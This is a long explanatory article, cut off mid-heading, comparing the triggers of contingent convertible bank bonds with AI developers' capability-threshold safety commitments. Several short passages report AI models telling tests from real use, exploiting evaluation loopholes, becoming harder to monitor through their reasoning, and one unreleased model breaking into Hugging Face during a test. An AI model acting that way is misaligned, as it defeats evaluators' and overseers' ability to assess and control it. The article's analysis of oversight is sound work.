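# What contingent convertible bonds teach about triggers for AI capability commitments

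## What are contingent convertible bonds and capability-threshold commitments?

A contingent convertible bond (CoCo) is a bank bond that turns into shares, or loses some or all of its value, if the bank gets into serious trouble. The contract defines serious trouble in advance, usually as the ratio of the bank's capital to its assets falling to a set level. The bond's *trigger* is the rule that ties a consequence to a measurement or a decision.

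Since September 2023, developers of advanced AI have made similar promises, called *capability-threshold commitments*. The developer promises to apply stated *safeguards* (security, access and monitoring measures) or to stop if tests show that a model has some dangerous ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. CoCos have existed since 2009, and economists have found several faults in their triggers. A trigger can fire too late, interested parties can manipulate it, it can deepen the crisis it responds to, and officials can use their discretion over it in ways that investors dispute. How far these faults apply to AI commitments depends on how similar the two arrangements are.

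### A bank's capital

A bank's assets are mostly the loans it has made and the securities it owns. It funds them with debt, which is what it owes depositors and bondholders, and equity, which is what remains for shareholders after subtracting the debt from the assets. When a borrower defaults, the bank's assets shrink but its debt stays the same, so the loss reduces its equity. A bank whose losses exceed its equity is insolvent.

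Regulators therefore require banks to keep a minimum amount of equity relative to their *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which risky assets count for more than safe ones. A loan to a company may count in full, while a government bond may count for little or nothing. The strictest measure of equity, Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), consists mainly of ordinary shares and retained profits. Most CoCos depend on the *CET1 ratio*, which is CET1 divided by risk-weighted assets.

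Banks also have layers of capital that rank above common equity. *A more effective capital framework for a crisis*, a discussion paper from Australia's banking regulator, APRA, gives the minimums, which follow the international standards known as Basel III. Common equity must be at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, common equity plus *Additional Tier 1* (AT1) at least 6%, and the total, including a layer called Tier 2, at least 8%. AT1 ranks just above shares, so its holders are normally next to take losses after the shareholders. It has no repayment date, and the bank may skip interest payments. Most CoCos are AT1.

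### What happens at the trigger

Suppose a bank has assets of 2,000, or 1,000 after risk weighting. It owes 1,950, including a CoCo of 15 with a trigger at a CET1 ratio of 5.125%. The other 50 of its assets is funded by common equity, so its CET1 ratio is 50 divided by 1,000, or 5.0%. That is below the trigger, which corresponds to equity of 51.25.

The bond now converts. Its holders give up their claim to 15 and receive new shares. The bank's debts drop to 1,935, its common equity rises to 65, and its CET1 ratio rises to 6.5%. Its assets stay at 2,000 because nobody has paid anything in. As Prescott (2011) notes in a footnote to *Contingent Capital*, conversion saves the bank interest but, unlike a sale of new shares, brings in no new cash. It therefore helps a bank that is short of equity but does little directly for one whose depositors are queuing to withdraw. APRA doubts that an extra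 1.5 percentage points, the gain in this example, would be enough by itself to rescue a bank in most scenarios.

Some CoCos are written down instead of converted. The bank cancels the debt of 15, its equity again rises to 65, and the holders receive no shares. The write-down can also be partial. Avdjiev, Kartasheva and Bogdanova (2013), in *CoCos*, describe notes that the Dutch bank Rabobank issued in March 2010, under which holders would lose 75% of the face value and receive the other 25% in cash. On those terms, the bank above would pay out 3.75 and have equity of 61.25, a ratio of about 6.1%. Critics objected that a bank in distress would have to find the cash to pay holders.

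Who loses, and how much, depends on these details. Conversion causes *dilution*, meaning that the new shares leave existing shareholders with a smaller portion of the company. Say the bank has 50 shares and the contract fixes the conversion price at 1 per share. The CoCo holders get 15 new shares and own 23% of the bank. If the contract instead uses the market price on the day, and the shares have fallen to 0.25, they get 60 new shares and own 55%. Avdjiev and colleagues note that heavy dilution gives shareholders a strong reason to keep the bank away from the trigger, while a fixed price protects them and weakens that reason. A common compromise is to use the market price with a floor. A write-down causes no dilution, and bondholders can lose everything while shareholders keep something, as happened at Credit Suisse in 2023.

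### Why banks began to issue them

Ordinary bank bonds are supposed to absorb losses too, but they do so only if the bank goes through some form of bankruptcy. In the crisis of 2007–2009, governments were mostly unwilling to let that happen. The bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 was very disruptive, and in other cases governments put in public money or issued guarantees, so taxpayers took on risks that bondholders had been paid to bear. Weak banks also could not easily rescue themselves by selling shares. Investors are most sceptical of a bank when it needs equity, and much of the benefit of their money would go to the bank's existing creditors, a problem economists call debt overhang.

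The economist Mark Flannery had proposed a remedy before the crisis, in a paper that circulated in 2002 and was published in 2005. Banks would arrange the equity in calm times by selling debt that turned into shares automatically if their capital ran low, so no one would have to persuade new investors in the middle of a panic. By 2009 he was calling these securities contingent capital certificates. American Banker's *Contingent Tools Can Fill Capital Gaps*, an opinion article from the time of the first American bank stress tests, explains that a $1,000 bond would become 50 shares if the share price were $20, or 100 shares if it were $10. The holder would receive $1,000 worth of shares either way. Conversion would dilute the existing shareholders, which would give them a reason to avoid the risks that led to it.

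The bonds' second purpose, which matters more for the comparison with AI, was to counter supervisors' tendency to be slow in ordering troubled banks to raise capital. *Contingent Capital Instruments for Large Financial Institutions* (Flannery 2014) describes conversion as a way to replace supervisors' discretion about whether a bank has enough capital with rules that specify when it needs new equity. Prescott likewise lists as an attraction of the bonds that an observable trigger would force regulators to act. People settle the response while they are calm and do not yet know who will have to pay for it, because they do not trust the decision they or others would make under pressure.

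After the bailouts regulators took up the idea with some enthusiasm, as Avdjiev, Bogdanova and colleagues (2017), in *The real consequences of CoCo issuance*, recount. Sundaresan and Wang (2010), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger*, list the early issues:

- Lloyds Banking Group, in Britain, on 5 November 2009, with a trigger at a core capital ratio of 5%. Albul, Jaffee and Tchistyi, in *Contingent Convertible Debt and Capital Structure Decisions*, put the size at $11.6 billion and the yield at 11%, four percentage points above that of traditional bonds.
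- Rabobank on 12 March 2010, with a trigger at an equity ratio of 7%.
- Credit Suisse on 14 February 2011, with a trigger at 7% or at the discretion of the Swiss banking regulator.

By June 2013 banks had issued about $70 billion of CoCos, roughly 80% of it in Europe, according to Avdjiev and colleagues. Over the same period they issued $4.1 trillion of senior unsecured debt. Basel III set 5.125% as the lowest trigger at which a CoCo could count as AT1, and issuers increasingly chose that level. A low trigger is cheaper for the bank because investors ask for less interest when conversion seems unlikely. Whenever the party subject to a rule can choose the threshold, it has a reason to choose the least demanding one that still qualifies.

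### Three kinds of trigger

The early issues show two of the three trigger designs. An *accounting trigger* depends on a figure the bank reports, usually the CET1 ratio. Anyone can look up the figure and compare it with the threshold in the contract. But the figure is updated only when the bank recalculates it, and it depends on the bank's own risk models.

A *market trigger*, the kind Flannery wanted, depends on a traded price, usually that of the bank's shares. Its supporters argue that the price moves as soon as investors learn something, that it is hard for the bank to manipulate, and that no regulator has to approve it. Sundaresan and Wang found no bank that had issued a bond with a market trigger by late 2011, and they argue that the design has a deep flaw in its pricing.

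In the remaining design, a regulator triggers the bond at the *point of non-viability*, when it judges that the bank cannot continue unaided. The regulator can consider problems that the reported ratio misses, but investors face uncertainty unless it makes clear when it would act. A CoCo can have more than one trigger, and the first one met imposes the loss. Basel III requires every AT1 bond to have a non-viability clause, so a typical AT1 CoCo combines an accounting trigger with a regulator's power to act sooner.

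### If-then commitments for AI

The closest AI equivalent of a capital ratio is an *evaluation*, a test or set of tests of what a model can do. A *capability threshold* is a described level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. A capability-threshold commitment states what the developer will do if evaluations show that a model has reached the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea early on, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if they are not ready.

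Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach a malicious person with no special training well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The commitment would require the developer to offer such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get this advice. The developer would also have to store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Both measures are necessary because anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that could not manage both should not deploy or even keep the model.

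Finding out whether a model has reached that point is harder than calculating a bank's capital ratio. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give novices some money, basic equipment and the model, ask them to build the weapon, and compare them with a control group without the model. Researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks that use a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that does not spread between people, but those studies are slow and expensive. The Carnegie Endowment also describes experiments in which a human expert plays the part of a future model over a chat channel, so that the transcripts can supply questions for quicker tests. When Karnofsky wrote, most evaluations were quick tests with chemistry or biology questions that are easier than the real task.

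If a model does badly on the easy version in a quick test of this sort, it probably cannot do the hard one. The developer learns little from a good score, since the model may have memorised similar questions. Even a poor score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard, because the same model may do much better with different prompts, extra training or additional tools. A serious evaluation therefore needs *elicitation*, the effort to bring out the most that the model can do. Because of this uncertainty, some developers leave a buffer and act when the tests suggest that a threshold is near, before anyone can show that the model has crossed it.

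*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares capability thresholds with thresholds based on training compute or risk. Training compute is easy to count but a poor guide to danger, since better methods can produce a dangerous model with less of it. Risk would be the most direct measure. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals doing a stated amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They regard such thresholds as more principled, but the data for estimating the risks are thin. Capability thresholds became the usual choice as a compromise. The CET1 ratio is a similar compromise, since it gives regulators a measurable stand-in for whether a bank will survive.

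### From one company's policy to the Seoul commitments

Capability-threshold commitments took shape in 2023, when Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September. The first version (Anthropic, 2023) focused on catastrophic risks, such as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic wrote that perhaps the policy's most notable feature was a commitment to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever their abilities outran the company's safety procedures.

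A week later, METR, a research organisation that had been advising on such policies, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It defined RSPs as statements of what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and of the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue. METR thought wide adoption would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and presented them as a first step.

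OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar documents. A document in which a developer sets out its thresholds and commitments is called a *safety framework*. Then in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, each agreed to publish one. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK government, the companies undertook to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to assess whether their models had breached them. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds. The commitments are explicitly voluntary, and companies may change their approaches if they say so publicly and give their reasons.

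Four more companies joined later. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counts twelve companies with published policies. Nine of these policies contain capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. So some published frameworks lack the kind of trigger that a CoCo has. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of the practices into law.

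### How the parts correspond

The table pairs the parts of a typical CoCo with those of a typical capability-threshold commitment. The pairings are inferred from how each arrangement works.

| Part | CoCo | Capability-threshold commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Usually the CET1 ratio; also a regulator's judgement of the bank's viability | Results of evaluations, read as evidence of a dangerous ability |
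| Who measures | The bank, under accounting and capital rules that a regulator supervises | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| Threshold | A number, such as 5.125% | Usually a description in words, with test results as a stand-in |
| Consequence | Conversion into shares, or write-down | Stronger safeguards, or a halt until they are ready |
| Who bears the cost | CoCo holders, and existing shareholders through dilution | The developer, through spending and delay, and customers who wait |
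| Who can change the rule | The bank only with its investors' agreement, within limits that regulators set | In most cases the developer, which is expected to explain the change |

The threshold and consequence rows leave out two practical difficulties on the AI side. A capital ratio of 5.0% is clearly below a trigger of 5.125%, but reasonable people can disagree about whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help. And a bank can convert a bond with an entry in its books, but a developer must have built its safeguards by the time they are needed. A trigger that goes off without warning may therefore be close to useless for an AI developer, though it is tolerable for a CoCo. Carnegie Endowment quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to increase hiring greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time for its next level of protection.

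Enforcement is a larger difference. A CoCo is a contract with outside investors who have money at stake and can go to court, and the bank cannot rewrite the trigger because it has become inconvenient. The people whom an AI commitment protects generally have no contract to enforce. Legislation narrows the gap somewhat. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR reproduces, requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that covers thresholds for catastrophic risk. But the developer still writes the thresholds, which is a bit like letting a bank choose its own trigger without the 5.125% floor.

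The other large difference is in what is being measured. Bankers may overstate a capital ratio, but the ratio has no aims of its own and does not change because it is being audited. Evaluators can't safely assume the same of an AI model. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish between tests and real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Like banking regulators, AI evaluators have to worry about the people who report the results, but they also have to worry about the model.

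## What do AI developers' commitments require, and have they been triggered?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all rewritten their safety frameworks since they first published them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is from April 2025. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, but its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety document from November, still has sections on the "High" and "Critical" levels of the 2025 version.

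All three companies have a threshold for help with biological weapons, which makes it the easiest one to compare.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | High: the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | CBRN uplift level 1: the model helps actors with low to medium resources, in reference scenarios, enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
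| Evidence of crossing | The company's overall analysis; it does not name the deciding tests in advance | Automated tests with preset warning scores, further studies if needed, then an overall judgement | "Early warning" tests and expert views, then a closer assessment |
| Safeguard | At least the protections already in place, including filters on dangerous requests, vetted access and security controls | Security controls during development, and safeguards against misuse before outside release | Safeguards and a safety case before outside release, and a recommended level of security for the weights |
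| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal group | An "appropriate governance function" |

CBRN is short for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The wording depends on "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe", none of which is defined by a number. Suppose novices complete 30% of the steps in a difficult laboratory protocol with the model's help and 20% without it. Someone at the company has to decide whether that is meaningful assistance. Two of the companies do specify a baseline. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI, so dangerous rival models don't make a model's own contribution look smaller. But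 both companies do consider rival models at the next step, when they judge how much risk remains after safeguards.

Anthropic's version is now mostly unconditional. The company promises to maintain or improve the protections it already applies against this kind of weapon, whatever the next model's tests show. It also recommends a more demanding standard for the whole industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that neither users nor anyone who steals the model's weights will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee that it will.

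### From a test score to a consequence

OpenAI describes the most mechanical process of the three. Every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score the company chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders.

Nothing after that is automatic. The group may find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper work such as a laboratory study or testing by human experts. OpenAI bases the finding on the scores together with "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so a score above the line does not by itself establish a crossing. If the group finds a crossing, it judges whether the planned safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation. The chief executive,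 or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the decision, which the board can reverse. The same person appoints the group's members and can act without consulting them.

Google DeepMind's equivalent of the indicative score is an alert threshold, which a model is supposed to reach before it reaches the dangerous level. When a model reaches the threshold, the company must assess how close the model is to the dangerous level and draw up a response plan. The plan will usually consist of safeguards, but it may include moving the alert threshold if the company concludes that the risk is acceptable and the dangerous level is still distant. Moving the threshold is reasonable if the test that triggered the alert turned out to be too easy. A similar term would still look odd in a bond contract, because it would let a bank whose capital ratio fell below 5.125% examine itself, conclude that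 it was healthy and lower the trigger.

The security requirement allows a similar exception. The company can apply the recommended security level or "otherwise" judge its security adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. One outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new section on governance thin and finds little external accountability for the company's internal judgements.

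Anthropic has moved furthest from a mechanical rule. It writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, discussing whether it believes it has crossed each threshold and whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and any resulting plans. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. In February 2026 the company also dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors do.

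### Thresholds with numbers in them

The thresholds for automated AI research look more precise. Anthropic will consider its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, plausibly in large part because of automation and in a way that seems likely to speed up progress even more. Doubling means achieving two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in "effective scale" (three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently), a year at double speed would bring a gain of roughly 81-fold (9 × 9).

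OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement can also be met in two ways, with either a superhuman research agent or several months in which a jump between model generations takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's test is whether AI can fully automate the work of any team at Google that is improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

No test produces these numbers. To apply the doubling rule, Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without much help from AI, which nobody can observe. Readers of the February 2026 version were unsure whether "doubling" referred to the rate of progress or to researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the rate of progress. In July it revised the threshold again, deciding that it would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research enormously but other factors slowed it down, leaving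 the overall pace unchanged. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A CET1 ratio also depends on estimates, but accountants agree on what its numerator and denominator are.

### The precautionary activations of 2025

Developers have nonetheless acted on their commitments. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which it had promised for models that could significantly help novices with such weapons. In one trial, reported in the model's system card, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 the score was 42%, or 1.7 times as much. Based on this and other tests, Anthropic decided that it could rule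 out the threshold for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4. It called the activation precautionary and said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

The protections included classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for weapons-related content), rewards for people who found ways around them, and more than a hundred security controls against theft of the model's weights. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to that danger.

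OpenAI did much the same on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates a computer for its user. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The safeguards included training the model to refuse, automatically monitoring conversations, and acting against the accounts of people who misused it. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same classification in August.

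When Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025, it reported that the model had enough knowledge about some stages of some weapons scenarios to reach the alert threshold for CBRN uplift level 1. Google added safeguards and kept evaluating whether the model had reached the level itself.

In each case the developer announced the finding and the release together, so outsiders cannot tell whether the commitment delayed anything. The safeguards were ready when the companies needed them, perhaps because the companies planned well, or perhaps because they were comfortable finding that a model was close to a threshold once compliance had become manageable. Public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

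### "Cannot rule out" and "has crossed"

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force when Opus 4 came out, doubt about whether a model had crossed a capability threshold was enough to require stronger safeguards. Anthropic could deploy or store a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the stronger safeguards were in place. A model that might have crossed a threshold did not meet the first condition, so Anthropic had to treat it as though it had crossed in order to release it.

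Suppose the threshold is a rise of 10 percentage points in a novice's chance of success, and a trial estimates the rise at 6 points, with a plausible range of 1 to 11. A developer that must act only once the model has been shown to cross the threshold does nothing, because most of the range is below 10. A second developer, which must act unless it can rule out a crossing, applies the safeguards, because the top of the range is above 10. If a larger trial then narrows the range to between 4 and 8, the second developer may drop the safeguards, so it has a reason to pay for good tests. The first developer does best with tests too weak to show a crossing, because it then doesn't have to act.

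The frameworks differ on how certain a developer must be that a model has crossed a threshold. In the passage that METR reproduces, Amazon promises safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind uses the opposite rule for one of its lower thresholds, which covers models that can work around basic oversight. A model reaches that threshold when the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control.

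CoCos have no equivalent of this rule. A bank reports its capital ratio as a single figure, and no accounting trigger converts a bond because the bank failed to prove that the figure was high enough. The precautionary standard is stricter than a bond contract in this respect, but its weakness is that the developer decides how much evidence is enough to rule something out.

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the lower of the two AI research thresholds then in force, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. If it had, the company would have had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out confidently and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would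 like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised when it released the previous model, Opus 4.5.

So when in doubt, Anthropic applied the safeguards in 2025, whereas in 2026 it reported "not crossed" but still did much of what a crossing would have required. The difference between the two responses was small because the main requirement was a written analysis. It would matter more if the safeguard were something like a year of security work.

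### Astra and the Critical threshold

The most serious activation so far concerns OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. The stated consequence is a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards, which is about as close to a conventional trigger as these frameworks get.

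Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that by 18 August OpenAI had paused work on Astra because the model might have reached that level. It paused about two weeks of the training that prepares models for release, and put its largest training run on hold. It also made new monitoring compulsory when training its most capable models. The system checks every token (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds roughly 20% to the computing needed.

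OpenAI had previously said that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* said that further evaluations had persuaded the company that the model did meet it, the first to do so. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes some of the evidence. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. This is much better evidence than a high score on a quiz. It is also easier to get in cybersecurity than in biology, since testers can run an attack on their own computers.

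OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later. According to InfoQ, the card also reported that the model had become substantially harder to monitor through its written reasoning, which is a concern because the model needs closer monitoring.

The Astra case counts in favour of the commitments, because OpenAI stopped valuable work over a suspicion, at a visible loss. But the rule requires a halt only until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards, so the company set its own conditions for resuming. In April 2025 OpenAI had said that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It announced the rewrite only after concluding that a model might already have become Critical.

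The breach in the title of Constantin's article occurred when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The new monitoring was not running on the OpenAI model. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A safeguard that depends on an estimate of a model's capability fails when the estimate is too low.

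### How specific are the frameworks?

The most detailed assessment of the documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), which scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. For each company and criterion, the assessors recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasons and a suggested improvement.

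Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without waiting for better science. On risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, even such a company would score only 39%.

The assessors looked for a rule that if a measurable indicator of risk reaches one level, a measurable indicator of the safeguards' strength must reach another. Both levels should be based on a stated *risk tolerance*, the probability and severity of harm that the company will accept. Every company scored below 25% on defining one. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, quantitative or qualitative. Most also attached phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps such as pausing development,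 and it was often unclear who had the final say. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold the companies to account.

The assessors scored what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what they do, so a score of 18% does not mean an 18% chance that a company will keep its word. They also checked whether a commitment was present rather than whether it was any good, and the scoring involved subjective judgement. The benchmark is demanding for a young industry, and one of the assessors, Siméon Campos, was lead author on the scheme behind it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced the versions that were current when the assessment came out. The finding about undefined thresholds is more reliable than the totals, because anyone can check it by reading the documents, and the current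 wording on biological weapons supports it.

### The case for leaving out the numbers

Microsoft argues in its framework, which METR quotes, that qualitative thresholds offer flexibility across models and contexts while understanding of AI risk is still developing.

Anthropic can argue from its experience with numerical rules. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, the first version of the policy set out required safeguards for each level of capability. It also required testers to use 1% of a model's training compute for elicitation and to leave a sixfold buffer before a threshold. After a year, Anthropic reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It dropped both figures in October 2024.

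In the same revision, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It gave three reasons: fixed tests may miss new dangers, they may be triggered well before the threshold of concern, and the most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. These are good reasons not to write a particular test into a policy for years. A bond can rely on the CET1 ratio because regulators have agreed on how to calculate it, but AI evaluation has no measure as settled.

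They are weaker reasons for having no figures at all. Before testing each new model, a company could state which results would count as crossing a threshold, and it could choose new tests for the next model. OpenAI's indicative thresholds already work roughly like this, although the framework does not give the scores. Even a precise number gives outsiders little to rely on if the company may choose to ignore it. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely much more on quantitative benchmarks than most developers do, but xAI's document describes thresholds that the company "may utilize".

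### Are these triggers?

AI developers' commitments do not have triggers like the accounting trigger in a CoCo. A holder of a Lloyds CoCo could tell from the bank's published capital ratio whether the bond should convert. Even with every test result, nobody outside Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind could tell whether a commitment on biological weapons had been triggered, because the companies have not said which results would be decisive. The automatic part of the process ends when a report goes to a committee or a closer assessment begins.

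These commitments more closely resemble the point-of-non-viability trigger, except that a regulator decides when a bank has reached that point. An AI developer assesses its own model, as if a bank's chief executive had to declare the bank non-viable. The developer also chooses the safeguards and decides whether they are adequate. All these decisions are subject to whatever constraints its board, its staff and the law can impose.

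Yet companies have made such declarations several times, on incomplete evidence. Something other than an automatic rule must have prompted them, perhaps conviction, reputation or the fear of being the company whose model helped a terrorist. It is hard to say how reliably such motives lead companies to act, because the public record consists mostly of cases in which they did. If another developer saw results like those for Opus 4 and quietly concluded that its model was fine, outsiders would have almost no way to show from the published frameworks that it was wrong.

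## Do reported measures cross the threshold in time?

A bank can report its capital honestly but too late for a CoCo to help, and an AI developer can do the same with a model's abilities. Accounting triggers act late mainly because the reported ratio is out of date, the usual trigger level is very low, and a bank can run out of cash while its capital still looks sound.

Banks calculate the CET1 ratio from their quarter-end accounts and publish it weeks later. The ratio may be out of date even at quarter-end, because a loan stays on the books at close to its full value until the bank accepts that the borrower will not repay.

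The usual trigger level of 5.125% makes this worse. APRA says Australia's major banks have CET1 ratios above 11%, so they would have to lose more than half of their common equity before their bonds converted. In Europe, supervisors add a bank-specific requirement to the basic minimum of 4.5%. *AT1* (2026), an analysts' note from the Dutch bank ING, says this puts the total minimum above 5.125% for most banks with a trigger at that level. Such a bank would breach its supervisor's requirement before it reached the trigger.

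A capital ratio hardly responds when depositors run on a bank and drain its cash, and it can even rise. A bank with equity of 100 and risk-weighted assets of 1,000 has a ratio of 10%. If depositors withdraw 200 and the bank pays them by selling company loans of 200 at book value, its equity is still 100, its risk-weighted assets fall to 800, and its ratio rises to 12.5%. If it had to sell the loans at a loss of 10, the ratio would still rise, to 11.25%. In both cases the ratio moves further from the trigger, even though the bank may be days from collapse.

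### Banco Popular

In June 2017, holders of AT1 bonds issued by Banco Popular, then Spain's sixth-largest bank, became the first in Europe to lose their money in a write-down. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, describes what led to the write-down in its *‘Failing or Likely to Fail’ Assessment of Banco Popular Español* (2017). In February, Banco Popular announced a loss of almost €3.5 billion for 2016, after setting aside €5.7 billion for bad loans and similar losses, and customers began to withdraw deposits. On 3 April, it disclosed that internal audits might significantly affect its accounts and that its chief executive was leaving after less than a year. A second wave of withdrawals then began and did not stop.

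Rating agencies downgraded Banco Popular, and newspapers wrote that it was urgently looking for a buyer. At the end of May the media reported that it might be wound down if it did not find one very soon. By 6 June it could not expect to make the payments due the next day, even with emergency lending from the central bank, and the ECB declared it failing or likely to fail. GlobalCapital's *A year on from the Banco Popular resolution* (2018) recounts that the authorities sold it to its competitor Santander for €1 and wiped out all its AT1 and Tier 2 debt.

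The last CET1 ratio that Banco Popular reported was 10.02%, for 31 March, 67 days before the ECB's decision. It had two AT1 bonds with a combined face value of €1.25 billion, and McCutcheon (2017), in *Banco Popular*, gives their triggers as 7% and 5.125%. Even a trigger at 10% would not have fired on the last reported ratio. Lower figures were available, but none was low enough to fire either bond's trigger. The rating agency DBRS put the ratio at 8.17% at the end of 2016 if the new capital rules were applied in full, without phase-in allowances. In a stress test that supervisors published in July 2016, the adverse scenario took the ratio down to 7.01% by 2018, according to a European Parliament briefing (2017), which is 0.01 percentage points above the higher trigger.

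Banco Popular was short of capital as well as cash. It had about €37 billion of bad loans and repossessed property, and had set aside 45% of their value against losses. It would have needed another €2.5 billion to match the average of its competitors, and another €5 billion to match the best of them. Depositors knew roughly this much from the press and the rating agencies, so they withdrew their money largely because of losses that its capital ratio did not yet include.

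McCutcheon, writing for an asset manager, concluded that investors had paid too much attention to the gap between a bank's capital ratio and its trigger. Once people think a bank is in difficulty, he argued, probably no capital level will reassure its depositors.

### Prompt corrective action

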